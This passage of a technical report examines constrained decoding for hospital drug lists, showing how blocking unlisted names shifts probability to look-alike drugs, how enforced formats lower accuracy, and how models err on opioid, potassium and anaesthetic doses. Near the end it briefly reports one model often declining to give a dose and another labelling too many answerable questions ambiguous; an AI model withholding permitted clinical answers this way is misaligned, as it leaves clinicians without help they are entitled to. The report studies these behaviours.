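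Keeping every listed name possible is a separate property from producing only listed names. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) calls software "over-constrained" if it rejects outputs that the schema allows. A program that wrongly blocked hydroxyzine would still produce only listed drugs, but it could never output hydroxyzine for any patient. *Language Models Need Some Space* (Cesario, 2026) reports that methods for practical programming languages typically either let some invalid programs through or reject some valid ones. A finite list avoids this trade-off because software can check every entry in advance.

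### How the conditions fail

Constrained decoding sometimes fails to block an invalid token, for example because the software checks only the start of a long token. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes this fault in an earlier method for program code. After "hydroxy", software with this fault might accept the token "zines" because it begins with "zine", producing "hydroxyzines" instead of "hydroxyzine".

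Commercial services also have gaps. Anthropic's current documentation, *Structured outputs*, warns that a listed value may be returned with different capitalization and no error message. A hospital could receive "Naproxen 250 MG oral Tablet", which a case-sensitive membership check would reject. Google Cloud's *Structured output* explains that the service ignores any schema field it does not support but still runs the request, so a developer may wrongly believe a rule is in force. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) points out that strictness also varies between vendors and versions.

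Some methods called constrained decoding do not block tokens. *Ontology-Constrained Generation of Domain-Specific Clinical Summaries* (Mehenni and Zouaq, 2024) describes a method that generates several candidate passages and scores them every few tokens. Passages score higher if they resemble the patient's notes and mention concepts that SNOMED CT links to the topic. This may steer the model towards relevant text, but the model can still invent a drug.

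Generation may also stop early, for example when a reply reaches the service's token limit. The cut can leave a fragment such as "hydr", which is not on the list, or a different valid entry. If "Naproxen 250 MG Oral Tablet" stops after the first word, the result is "Naproxen", which is a real RxNorm entry and passes a membership check. In JSON, the missing closing quotation mark would reveal the cut. Without such a marker, the receiving software has to check the stop reason that the service sends with each reply. It also has to check the stop reason to detect refusals. If Claude declines a request for safety reasons, Anthropic lets the refusal message override the schema, and the reply still has the status code of a successful request.

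The list may be out of date. If the hospital removes a drug on Tuesday and the software still uses Monday's tree, the model can still output that drug because it is valid on Monday's list. Rebuilding the tree is quick, and De Cao and colleagues could add new entries by adding their names, without retraining the model. Deciding which list to use is harder. In the discharge-summary test described earlier, Born and colleagues found that Amazon's medical coding service returned real codes from 14 editions of SNOMED CT, from organisations on four continents.

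Duplicate names cause a different problem. De Cao and colleagues assumed that each entry has its own name, as Wikipedia articles do. If a formulary has two rows called "Morphine 10 MG", one for a tablet and one for an injection, the model can produce the name correctly and the pharmacy still won't know which product to supply. Adding the dosage form to each name would solve this.

The constraint covers only the fields the developer applies it to. A form might pair an enumerated drug field with a free-text field for instructions. The model could then choose hydroxyzine from the list and write "take with belvocillin", an invented drug, in the instructions. An "other (please specify)" option would also allow invented names.

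### What the guarantee leaves out

The proof doesn't refer to the patient or the model, so it would also hold for a program that picked permitted tokens at random. Xu and Bouyarmane write that with very large lists, accuracy is "bounded by the model, not the decoder".

Suppose a doctor wants hydroxyzine for a patient with itching, and the model fills in the form like this:

`{"drug": "hydralazine", "dose_mg": 25, "reason": "itching"}`

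Every field satisfies the schema because hydralazine is on the list, 25 is a number, and the reason is text. The dose looks normal too, since 25 mg is a common dose of both drugs. Only someone who knows what hydralazine is for would see that it doesn't match the reason.

If the model had written hydroxyzine, the order would have matched what the doctor intended but could still have been wrong for the patient. Hydroxyzine can cause dangerous heart rhythms in people with long QT syndrome, and the form has no field for that condition. The dose could also have been 250 instead of 25, because the dose field accepts any number.

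A constraint can cause an error if the schema requires an answer that the input doesn't contain. OpenAI warns that a model will always try to follow the schema, which can lead to hallucinations when the input is unrelated to the schema. If a note mentions no medicine but the schema requires one, the model has to name a drug. OpenAI suggests telling the model in the prompt to return empty values in such cases, but this works only if the schema permits them.

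Permitting an empty answer also has a risk, because the model may return one even when there are facts to list. The grammar in the Wikidata test allowed an empty list of facts, and the LLaMA models always rated that output most probable. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* explains that each further token lowers the probability of the whole text, so a long correct answer can score below an empty one. Adjusting the score for length fixed this. In a hospital, a grammar that permits an empty medication list would accept one even for a patient who takes six drugs.

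### Asking and retrying

The simplest alternative to constrained decoding is to ask the model in the prompt to answer only from the list. Xu and Bouyarmane compared the two methods using six downloadable models and four sets of short texts, such as bank customers' questions to be sorted into 76 categories. With the prompt alone, at least 95% of the answers were valid in only 8 of the 24 combinations of model and test. The smallest model did worst on the bank questions, where only 6.6% of its answers were on the list. On lists of 500 to 5,000 entries, between 84% and 98% of answers were valid. Larger commercial models would probably do better, though still without a guarantee.

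Another approach is to check each answer and ask again if it is not on the list. If the model gives a valid answer with probability v, and the tries are independent, the chance that n tries all fail is:

(1 − v)ⁿ

With v = 0.88, as in the hypothetical hospital at the start, all three tries fail about twice in a thousand cases. But for a drug that rarely appears in the model's training data, v might be 0.05, and then all three fail 86% of the time. If the software always picks the most probable token, a retry with the same prompt will usually repeat the same answer. The program therefore needs a rule for when to stop retrying. *Synthetic Hospital*, the collection of artificial patient records described earlier, retried up to three times when a reply lacked required parts.

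Retrying after an unlisted answer has two advantages over constrained decoding. Repeated failures show that the model has trouble with a case, whereas constrained decoding always returns a listed drug, so there are no failures to notice. Retrying with random sampling also preserves the relative probabilities of the listed names. If the model gives hydroxyzine twice the probability of hydralazine, hydroxyzine will be accepted twice as often. Constrained decoding can change that ratio because it rescales the probabilities at every step and chooses the start of a name before it reaches the later tokens it must block.

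### Replacing a name with its nearest neighbour

A program can also repair an unknown name by replacing it with the listed name that looks most like it. One common tool is difflib, a module of the Python programming language. It finds the longest run of letters that two names share, then looks for further shared runs on either side of it. The score is:

score = 2 × matching letters / total letters in both names

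Penicillin and penicillamine share 10 letters, "penicill" and "in". The names have 10 and 13 letters, so the score, twice the matches divided by the total letters, is 20/23, or 0.87. Some lists contain penicillamine but not penicillin, like the lists of individual drugs in the allergy menus that NHS England warned about. With such a list, a program that accepts scores of 0.70 or more will replace the antibiotic with the arthritis drug.

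Synthetic Hospital uses difflib with this cut-off, but for diagnosis names, not drugs. Its software first looks up the code the model suggested, then searches for an exact match to the name, and only then accepts a similar name with a score of at least 0.70. This last step settled 4.3% of 53,746 diagnosis mentions, or about 2,300. When matching names to SNOMED CT, the project sets the cut-off for similar spellings at 0.95 for diagnoses and 0.90 for findings.

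A stricter cut-off helps with drugs up to a point. The table gives difflib scores for six pairs, all in lower case.

| Name the model wrote | Listed name | Score | Accepted at 0.70 | Accepted at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| penicilin (a misspelling) | penicillin | 0.95 | yes | yes |
| prednisone | prednisolone | 0.91 | yes | yes |
| penicillin | penicillamine | 0.87 | yes | no |
| hydralazine | hydroxyzine | 0.73 | yes | no |
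| belvocillin (invented) | cloxacillin | 0.73 | yes | no |
| hctz (an abbreviation) | hydrochlorothiazide | 0.35 | no | no |

The two names refer to the same drug only in the first and last pairs. A cut-off of 0.90 accepts the misspelling, but it also swaps prednisone for prednisolone, a different steroid. Both cut-offs reject HCTZ, a common abbreviation for hydrochlorothiazide.

Repair works well for typing errors when the intended drug is on the list. When the intended drug is missing, the program picks the most similar name on the list, so any wrong drug it accepts has a look-alike name. People find these substitutions the hardest to notice. The program also uses only the spelling, while a constrained model can use the doctor's note. Belvocillin is not a real drug, so there was no correct name to recover, but repair turns an order that a pharmacy would have stopped into one for a real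 antibiotic.

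## What happens to accuracy when invalid answers are blocked

How much a constrained model can still use the doctor's note depends on what happens to the probability it had assigned to the blocked answers.

### Where the probability goes

Suppose a doctor's note describes a patient with sickle cell disease who needs hydroxyurea. The formulary is the one in the prefix tree above, which lists only hydralazine, hydroxyzine and hydroxychloroquine. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that the model begins with either "hydralazine", written as one token, or "hydroxy". The probabilities are invented:

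- The first token is "hydroxy" (0.9) or "hydralazine" (0.1).
- After "hydroxy" comes "urea" (0.95), "zine" (0.03) or "chloroquine" (0.02).

Without a constraint, the model answers hydroxyurea with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. This is the blocked probability, the total probability the unconstrained model gives to answers the constraint forbids. The three listed drugs share the other 0.145.

The most faithful way to enforce the list is exact conditioning, which removes the forbidden answers and keeps the listed ones in their original proportions. If V is the list, p(y) is the model's probability for a name y, and p(V) is the total for all the names in V, then:

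q(y) = p(y) / p(V), for every y in V

Here p(V) is 0.145, so each listed drug becomes about 6.9 times as probable as before.

Ordinary constrained decoding rescales at every token instead. At the first step it blocks nothing, because both tokens can lead to a listed name, so "hydroxy" keeps its 0.9. Only at the second step does it block "urea". "Zine" and "chloroquine" then divide everything between them, with 0.03 / 0.05 = 0.6 and 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4. In general:

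step-by-step probability of y = p(y) / (a₁ × a₂ × …)

Each a is the total probability of the permitted tokens at one step in generating y, so the divisor varies by name. It is 1 for hydralazine and 0.05 for the two names that begin with "hydroxy", so those two become 20 times as probable.

| Drug | No constraint | Exact conditioning | Step-by-step blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroxyurea (not listed) | 0.855 | 0 | 0 |
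| Hydralazine | 0.100 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Hydroxyzine | 0.027 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| Hydroxychloroquine | 0.018 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

None of the three listed drugs treats sickle cell disease. Exact conditioning usually selects a blood pressure drug, and step-by-step blocking usually selects an antihistamine. If the software always picks the most probable token, it selects the antihistamine every time. Step-by-step blocking favours names that begin like the missing one, so it can cause a look-alike error when the right drug isn't in the formulary.

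The order also looks normal, because the pharmacy sees only "hydroxyzine" and no failed membership check. The software could record the blocked probability as a warning, but it would have to include probability it blocked on paths other than the one it took, since it blocks nothing on the way to hydralazine.

### When the right drug has another name

The two methods differ in a more useful way when the right drug is on the list under a name to which the model gives a lower probability. A British formulary, for example, lists paracetamol, a common painkiller that Americans call acetaminophen. Suppose the model gives "acet" a probability of 0.8 as the start of its answer and "paracetamol" 0.2. After "acet", it gives "aminophen" a probability of 0.99 and splits the rest between acetazolamide, a glaucoma drug (0.006), and acetylcysteine, an antidote to paracetamol overdose (0.004).

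Exact conditioning returns paracetamol 96% of the time. Step-by-step blocking returns it only 20% of the time, because in the other 80% of cases the software has already accepted "acet" before it blocks "aminophen". Those cases end in acetazolamide (48% of all answers) or acetylcysteine (32%).

Programmers have the same problem when a software library renames a function. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and Li, 2025) gives an example from PyTorch, a machine learning library, in which the user wants to calculate the rank of a matrix. The model gives the old name, matrix_rank, a probability of 57%, and the current name, linalg.matrix_rank, 19%. A different function, matrix_power, gets 0.2%. The old name no longer works in the user's version, but other valid names also begin with "matrix", so the software that blocks invalid names allows it. The software then blocks "rank", which had over 99% of the probability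 at that point. As a result, matrix_power, which doesn't calculate rank, ends up with 58%, nearly 300 times its original probability, while the correct name rises only to 20%.

AdapTrack is a decoding method that can go back and change earlier tokens:

1. The software generates tokens until it finds that it must block some of the possible next ones.
2. It recalculates the probability of each earlier token without the blocked continuations. In the example, "matrix" falls from 60% to 0.55%.
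3. It keeps the earlier token with a probability equal to the new figure divided by the old one, here about 0.9%. Otherwise it replaces the token and continues from there.

AdapTrack's developers prove that it preserves the model's own probability ratios between the answers explored so far. They tested it on 419 functions of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, whose names had gained a longer prefix in a new version. With no constraint, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 Coder gave the correct new name 7% of the time. Step-by-step blocking raised this to 18%, and AdapTrack raised it to 55%. On 1,000 real program files, the three rates were 22%, 36% and 49%.

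Ordinary blocking improved accuracy but failed to use much of what the model had learned. Something similar might happen with a formulary that lists familiar drugs under unfamiliar names, though nobody appears to have tested AdapTrack on one.

### Other repairs and their limits

Sampling at random until an answer is valid also keeps the original proportions, and would take about seven tries on average in the hydroxyurea example. For a finite list, the software can instead compute the model's probability for every entry and divide each by the sum. This is exact, but the software has to score the whole formulary for each order instead of following one path through it.

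Neither method suits a grammar that permits an enormous number of outputs, so researchers have developed sampling methods that approximate exact conditioning. *The Parser Already Knows*, by Özgü, Wu and colleagues, describes several. Some record which beginnings led to dead ends and avoid them later. Others generate whole answers, then revise or reject them. Still others develop many partial answers in parallel and give each a weight. These methods are slow because they sample repeatedly.

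Özgü and colleagues illustrate the bias with strings of five binary digits. Their grammar permits 00000 and all 16 strings that start with 1. A model that gives every string the same probability should write 00000 one time in 17. Under step-by-step blocking, it writes 00000 half the time, because the first digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and 00000 is the only permitted string that starts with 0.

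Their own repair, called SHIM, is a small statistical model trained beforehand. It estimates how likely each permitted token is to lead to a valid output, using information the blocking software already tracks, such as its current position in the grammar. The software then multiplies each token's probability by that estimate. On 12 of 14 grammars for short logical formulas, one version of SHIM came at least as close to exact conditioning as ordinary blocking did. It took 2.5 seconds per output on average, compared with 3.0 for ordinary blocking and 16.6 for one of the sampling methods. The researchers measured how closely the outputs followed the model's own probabilities, but not whether the outputs were right.

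Exact conditioning can recover knowledge that blocking distorts, but it can't add knowledge about the drug or the patient. If a model prefers a wrong listed drug to the right one by ten to one, conditioning preserves that ratio. If the right drug is missing from the list, conditioning preserves the ratios among the wrong drugs, and the model may never have learned anything useful about which of them would do the least harm.

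### Why blocking alone should not lower accuracy

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that blocking invalid answers cannot reduce the chance of a right answer if the constraint permits the right answer and the prompt and any reasoning before the answer are the same with and without blocking.

The proof uses the step-by-step formula above. Blocking divides the probability of the right answer by a₁ × a₂ × …, and since none of these totals can be greater than one, that probability can't fall. In the PyTorch example, the correct name's probability rose from 19% to 20%. The first condition fails for hydroxyurea, whose probability falls from 0.855 to zero.

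But by the same reasoning, blocking cannot make any wrong answer on the list less probable either. It moves probability from invalid answers to valid ones, both correct and wrong. In the PyTorch example, almost all of that probability went to wrong answers.

Accuracy can still fall if the constraint changes what the model writes before its answer. For example, an output format with room only for the answer prevents the model from working through the problem first.

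### The Constraint Tax

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) measured such losses in three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or a cheap computer. Each model answered 1,000 computer-generated problems in five different ways. The problems included two-step sums, true-or-false logic, and keeping track of objects as people swapped them. The two ways that matter most here are asking for JSON in the prompt and using software to enforce a JSON form with a single field for the answer.

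Enforcing the form raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. Valid but wrong outputs rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. There was no list of permitted names, so "valid" means that the output fitted the form.

The fall in accuracy overstates the practical loss. Some of the right answers in the prompt-only test were inside broken JSON, which a program could not have used. Counting those as invalid gives the three-way split used throughout this report:

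| Method | Correct | Invalid | Valid but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON requested in the prompt | 12.0% | 38.5% | 49.5% |
| JSON enforced | 11.0% | 0.0% | 88.9% |

Blocking invalid answers eliminated them but did not increase the share of usable correct answers. The software that receives these answers would report no errors, although almost nine in ten were wrong.

The effect of blocking invalid answers varied by task. On the object-tracking problems, accuracy fell from 29% to 17%, even though nearly all the outputs were already valid without blocking. On true-or-false logic, the share of answers that were both correct and valid rose from 27% to 33%, because the models had often put the right value in a malformed object.

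The change in accuracy also varied by model. Two Qwen models lost 12 and 20 percentage points, while SmolLM2, which was poor at producing JSON when only asked to, gained about six. A larger Qwen model with 3 billion parameters fell from 39.0% to 23.7%.

In a separate test by Ray, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every output was valid whether or not the software enforced the form, but enforcing it lowered accuracy from 91.5% to 48.0%. In 102 of the 104 wrong entries, the only error was the length of the meeting. For example, a request for 30 minutes with Leo became an entry for 180 minutes, which a calendar would accept.

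Blocking invalid outputs cannot easily explain this result. If all the unconstrained outputs were valid, there was almost nothing to block, and the two methods should have given nearly the same answers. The enforced format was probably stricter than the validity check, for example by fixing the order of the fields or the spacing. A software fault is also possible. SmolLM2's accuracy changed when Ray switched to another program to run the models, and that program needed a patch before the tests would work. The calendar result is therefore good evidence that enforcing a format can make a working system worse, but weaker evidence about the effect of blocking invalid outputs.

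### Asking for a form and enforcing it

Two other studies tried to separate the effect on accuracy of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it, and they reached opposite conclusions. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six downloadable models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, science and logic puzzles. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by only another 1.6.

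Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, found nearly the reverse on competition mathematics. Across six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, asking for JSON in the prompt lowered accuracy by at most 5.2 points, while enforcing it in software lowered accuracy by a further 9 to 28 points. The largest model scored 76.0% with a plain prompt, 70.8% when the prompt asked for JSON and 47.6% when the software enforced it.

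Differences between the forms may explain much of the disagreement. The forms Lee and colleagues print have a field for reasoning before the answer. The form in Reddy and colleagues' worked example has only an answer field, as does the one in Ray's main test. A model asked to fill in an answer-only form can still write out its reasoning first, but enforcing the form prevents this.

In the worked example, the constrained model was asked to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and answered 27. The right answer is 14, and 27 is the value of 2x − 1, so the model seems to have stopped halfway. When it could write a draft first, it answered 14.

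Choosing from a few given options may take less working out. *The Hidden Cost of Structure* (Schall and de Melo, 2025) tested 11 models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. On a multiple-choice exam, most scores changed little when the answer had to follow the opening characters of a JSON object. Mistral 7B, for example, went from 61% to 60%. Llama 3 8B was among the exceptions, falling from 54% to 41%. The models chose among the same options in both conditions, so the test measured the effect of the format, not of blocking invalid answers.

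Some of the reported losses may have other causes. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios. A 2024 study by Tam and colleagues reported such losses, but Nguyen and colleagues found mistakes in its prompts. In one task with seven possible answers, the prompt told the model to choose from four.

### Letting the model reason first

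If the lost working is the main problem, the remedy is to let the model reason freely and apply the constraint only to its final answer. Researchers have tried several versions:

- **Two calls:** the model answers in ordinary language, then a second call puts the answer into the required form.
- **Hidden reasoning:** the model writes its reasoning in a scratchpad before it produces the constrained output.
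- **A switch within one reply:** the model reasons freely until it produces a chosen token, and the software then turns the constraint on.

Lee and colleagues compared the two-call method with hidden reasoning in 72 combinations of model, task and format. The two-call method significantly improved accuracy in 42 combinations and lowered it in 2. Hidden reasoning improved accuracy in 43 and lowered it in 11. Reddy and colleagues also used two calls, applying the constraint to the second. On school mathematics problems, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 15% when the form was enforced from the start and 39% with two calls. A 14-billion-parameter model improved from 86% to 95%.

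The switch comes from Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, an earlier paper by much the same group that proved the result above. These are its figures for Llama 3 8B:

| Task | Constraint from the start | Second model extracts the answer | Constraint after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 48.9% | 74.7% | 77.9% |
| Joining the last letters of words | 28.0% | 70.1% | 70.3% |
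| Tracking swapped partners or objects | 15.7% | 27.0% | 39.2% |

The gains were much smaller for Gemma 2 9B, which scored 50.5% on the swapping task whether the constraint came early or late. What triggers the constraint matters too. When an opening curly bracket could also trigger it, the software sometimes interrupted the model mid-reasoning, and accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by over 30%. Waiting for the end-of-text token largely solved this.

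### Slips that a late constraint corrects

A constraint applied after reasoning can also correct small errors. In one puzzle, the model had to choose a letter from A to E to show who Bob was dancing with after a series of swaps. Without the constraint, its answer ended with "Helga!", which a program that checks for a letter would reject. When restricted to letters, the model answered A, the option for Helga.

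The constraint did not improve the model's reasoning. The model got the second swap wrong and reached the right partner only because that mistake did not affect Bob's final position.

The later paper, *Constrained Decoding*, gives another example. A model had to join the last letters of "Camilo Becky Eliza Rebecca". It correctly listed o, y, a and a, but then answered "oya". When constrained to exactly four letters, it wrote "oyaa".

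Nguyen and colleagues measured this effect by keeping the prompt and required output format the same and switching the blocking on or off. Enforcing JSON after the reasoning made little difference for most models. Adding the four-letter rule raised accuracy by up to 17.4 points, from 53.6% to 71.0% for Llama 3 8B. Even a model with 27 billion parameters gained about four points on a harder version with eight names. Some of the study's other comparisons overstate the constraint's benefit, because the marking rejected valid JSON inside a code block, which many programs would accept.

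The four-letter rule helped because every right answer satisfied it. A formulary can help in the same way if it contains the drug the patient needs. If the model reasons its way to hydroxyzine but then misspells it, limiting its output to listed drugs would very probably produce the right name, because the reasoning has made every other listed drug unlikely.

Now suppose the reasoning leads to hydroxyurea, which the formulary doesn't list. Reasoning before answering raises the model's probability for hydroxyurea from 0.855 towards one, but the constraint blocks that answer. The software then picks among the other three drugs using the tiny probabilities left on them, so better reasoning doesn't prevent a wrong answer.

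Storing the model's reasoning makes some of these errors easier to detect. The reasoning might recommend hydroxyurea while the order lists hydroxyzine, and a pharmacist who read both would see the contradiction. When the reasoning itself is based on a factual error, it can agree with the order. For example, a model that mistakes antazoline for naphazoline can produce consistent reasoning for the wrong drug and then output that drug's name.

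### Larger models and real drug lists

The arithmetic of blocking depends only on a model's probabilities, so it applies to models of any size. A larger model may even assign a higher probability to a drug that is missing from the list, and blocking then removes more of its probability. The proof that blocking alone does no harm also holds at any size, under the same conditions.

The losses that Ray measured probably shrink in stronger models. Lee and colleagues tested three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, and all three did slightly better on average with enforced JSON than with free text. But GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score fell from 89% to about 30% when the software enforced XML, a less common format, because the model often wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" in the answer field. All three are cheaper, faster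 models rather than their makers' largest, so these results do not cover the strongest systems.

None of these experiments used a formulary. Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to constraints that affect the content of an answer, as a drug list does. The closest medical test is in *Thinking Before Constraining*, which included a task with 49 possible diagnoses. Interrupting the reasoning early made little difference on classification tasks like this one, so accuracy may fall less when a model chooses a drug from a short list than when it does arithmetic. But some prescriptions depend on calculations or on several facts about the patient, and accuracy on those might fall more.

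A small experiment in *Constrained Decoding* more closely resembles the problem of a missing drug name. Four models had to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, but the software blocked those two words and allowed only alternatives such as "favorable" and "disappointing". Accuracy was 6 to 9 points lower than without the constraint. Each blocked word had several good substitutes, whereas a drug missing from a formulary may have none.

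It is also unknown how often step-by-step blocking picks a drug because its name begins like the one the model would have given without the constraint. A hospital could find out by running the same notes through its model with and without the constraint. For each unlisted drug in the unconstrained answers, a pharmacist would record whether the replacement was the same drug under another name, an acceptable alternative or a mistake. Comparing the mistakes with the results of exact conditioning would show how many came from the blocking method and how many from the model or the list.

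## Doses, units and forms that a list of names does not check

Besides the drug, an order gives a dose, unit, route, form and frequency. A schema can list permitted values for each of these fields, but an order that uses only permitted values can still be dangerous.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *RxEval* that methotrexate treats rheumatoid arthritis at low oral doses and cancer at high intravenous doses. Patients with arthritis normally take it once a week. Each field in an order for "methotrexate, 10 mg, by mouth, daily" is normal on its own, but a patient who follows the order takes seven times the weekly amount, which can be fatal. Bayati, who helped develop a language model that translates doctors' instructions for pharmacies, explains in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article that training barely penalises a model for changing "weekly" to "daily", because only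 one word among many is wrong.

A dosing schedule can also stay within one limit for a drug while exceeding another. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a Reddit question about taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day. GPT-4o-mini approved it because the 4,000 mg total did not exceed the general daily maximum, but each dose was double the 1,000 mg single-dose limit.

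A model can arrive at a wrong dose in several ways:

- It recalls the wrong rule, such as a wrong ratio for converting one opioid painkiller to another.
- It knows the rule but makes an arithmetic mistake.
- It misplaces a decimal point or confuses units, such as milligrams and micrograms, so the dose is wrong by a factor of 10 or 1,000.
- It chooses a form that does not suit the dose or frequency.
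- It ignores a fact about the patient, such as poor kidney function.

A calculator prevents arithmetic mistakes but cannot correct a wrong rule, so a hospital needs to know which kind of error its model makes.

### A wrong ratio, applied consistently

Opioids differ in strength, so a doctor who switches a patient from one to another has to convert the dose. Marton, Corpman and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on this task in *Prompt-engineering improves clinical safety of large language models for opioid equipotency conversion*. They wrote fictional cases and reworded each one in four ways without changing the clinical situation. They also asked for conversions between pairs of opioids at random doses, equivalent to 5 to 120 mg of morphine a day. An answer counted as tightly accurate if it was 0.85 to 1.15 times the expected dose, and broadly accurate if it was 0.6 to 1.7 times.

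Without help, the models generally did poorly on the tight measure. For any given pair of opioids, each model kept producing similar wrong ratios, though these varied widely between models and between pairs. A model that multiplies correctly by the wrong conversion factor would produce this pattern. For example, a common conversion table treats 30 mg of oral morphine as equivalent to 20 mg of oral oxycodone, so 60 mg of morphine becomes 40 mg of oxycodone. A model that treated the two drugs as equally strong would answer 60 mg, which is 1.5 times the expected dose but still broadly accurate. For 90 mg of morphine, it would answer 90 mg and be wrong by the same proportion.

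Differences in wording accounted for 76% of the variation among responses to the same scenario, so rephrasing a question might expose an error that repeating it is unlikely to reveal. Adding reference tables and explanations of units to the prompt helped greatly. With these additions, over half of the models gave a high proportion of answers very close to the correct value when converting doses to morphine equivalents. At least three of the five researchers, including Marton, work at Google, which develops language models.

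Newer models can also make the same mistake consistently. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested 12 models in October 2026 on medical physics calculations, most of them about radiation rather than drugs. The questions gave the necessary numbers but left out some rules that a physicist should know, such as the correction for the distance between the radiation source and the tumour. Claude Sonnet 5.5 omitted this correction in 19 of 20 calculations, which made the machine setting 3.0% to 6.5% too high. In five of those answers, it wrote that no correction was needed. With more reasoning effort, it still omitted the correction in 14 of 20.

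### When the question supplies the rule

Models did much better on the nine dose calculations in *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?* (2025). GPT-4o and Claude 3 scored 100% and Llama 3 8B scored 66%, while 101 nurses from children's and newborn wards averaged 93%. Such questions usually state the prescribed dose per kilogram and the strength of the liquid, which leaves only the arithmetic. That would explain how models from 2024 could get perfect scores while models tested in 2026 converted opioids wrongly.

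But nine questions are too few to show that a model is safe. A model that gets 28% of such questions wrong has about a 5% chance of answering all nine correctly. A perfect score also does not carry over to other work with children's medicines. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models* describes a test in which four AI tools looked for errors in dosing and drug choice in 60 children's prescriptions. GPT-4o was right on 76.7% of the English versions. Accuracy across the four tools, which included GPT-5, ranged from 53.3% to 93.3%. All four were right in both test languages on only 23 prescriptions.

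Nusrat's results give a better estimate of how often current models make arithmetic errors. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 answered between 99.3% and 100% of the calculations correctly without running code. The grading program marked nine of their 2,100 answers wrong. Four of those nine followed an official report on points that the questions misstated or left open. Of the five real errors, two came from a missing or wrong rule, and three were misplaced decimal points that made a dose ten times too large or too small.

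Three tenfold errors in 2,100 answers is a rate of one in 700. If the rate were the same for drug doses, a hospital that used these models for 700 dose calculations a day would get about one tenfold error a day.

One remedy is to have ordinary software do the arithmetic. Ming, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding*, trained three small models to write a short program for each calculation, which a computer then ran. Accuracy rose by 20 to 30 percentage points. The models may also have learned medical formulas from the training examples, so better arithmetic may not account for the whole gain.

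A program that a system generates to convert a dose can also contain a wrong rule. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) describes a case in which the system had to convert a patient's oral dose of 162.935 mg of hydrocortisone to the equivalent dose of dexamethasone, another steroid. The system extracted both drugs, the dose and the route correctly, but its program contained an error and gave the wrong result. Faulty rules in these programs were the main source of error in steroid conversions.

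### Rules that depend on the patient

Hospitals often give potassium to patients whose blood contains too little, but even a small dosing error can cause a fatal heart rhythm. *Don't stop the heart* (June 2026) tested GPT-5-chat on 20 potassium cases, running each three times with a dosing guideline written by a panel of clinicians and three times without it. The researchers asked about the dose, the route, how often to repeat blood tests and what else to do for the patient.

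Average accuracy rose from 45% to 65% with the guideline, and errors fell from 165 to 104. Every response expressed high confidence, so confidence could not be used to identify the wrong answers. Questions about the dose and about other treatments produced the most errors, with and without the guideline.

The guideline probably helped less than the opioid tables because a conversion needs only one ratio, whereas a potassium dose also depends on things like kidney function and the patient's other drugs. When 54 clinicians reviewed the cases, they agreed with the answer key's recommended treatment only 66.8% of the time, so some of the model's "errors" may have been reasonable choices, and part of the improvement may come from telling the model what this panel preferred.

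Kousar and colleagues chose a task with less room for disagreement. They collected 230 questions about taking paracetamol or ibuprofen, most of them from Reddit, and labelled each one "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" using the limits on American product labels. "Ambiguous" usually meant that the question left out something essential, such as the time of the last dose. Eight models responded to each question five times, and the researchers took each model's most common response as its answer.

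The models' accuracy ranged from 45% to 62%, while answering "no" every time would have scored 50%. They approved between 14% and 61% of the forbidden doses. Their stated confidence was only slightly higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

Giving the models the label information raised accuracy for all eight, but the median gain was only 3.7 percentage points. GPT-5.6-terra, the newest model in the test, improved from 55% to 67%. But the share of ambiguous questions it recognised fell from 79% to 67%, and the share also fell for five other models. A sheet of dosing limits may make a model more likely to calculate an answer even when a number it needs is missing.

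When given a checklist for finding missing information, GPT-5.4-mini approved none of the forbidden doses, but its accuracy fell from 62% to 31%, apparently because it labeled too many questions ambiguous.

#### Adjusting for weight, age and kidneys

In some cases, a formula can include the relevant facts about the patient. For local anaesthetics, the simplest version is:

maximum dose (mg) = weight (kg) × limit for the drug (mg per kg)

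Suppan, Fubini and colleagues used a stricter version in *Performance of 3 Conversational Generative Artificial Intelligence Models*. Their version caps the weight at 70 kg and uses the patient's ideal weight if that is lower. It then reduces the maximum by 20% for patients with one risk factor, such as being 70 or older, pregnant or in poor kidney health, and by 30% for those with two or more.

Suppose the limit is 3 mg per kg, and the patient is a tall 75-year-old who weighs 80 kg and has failing kidneys. The simple formula allows 80 × 3 = 240 mg. The stricter one caps the weight at 70 kg and multiplies by 0.7 to account for age and kidney function, so it allows 70 × 3 × 0.7 = 147 mg. A model that used the simple formula would exceed the safe maximum by 63%, even if it multiplied correctly.

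In June 2024, Suppan and colleagues gave ten invented cases to ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. ChatGPT exceeded the maximum safe dose in nine, and its recommendations averaged about three times the limit. Copilot exceeded it in six of the nine cases with results, while Gemini often declined to give a dose. Ignoring risk factors alone would not normally triple a dose, so the models probably made other mistakes too. Much stronger versions have since replaced all three.

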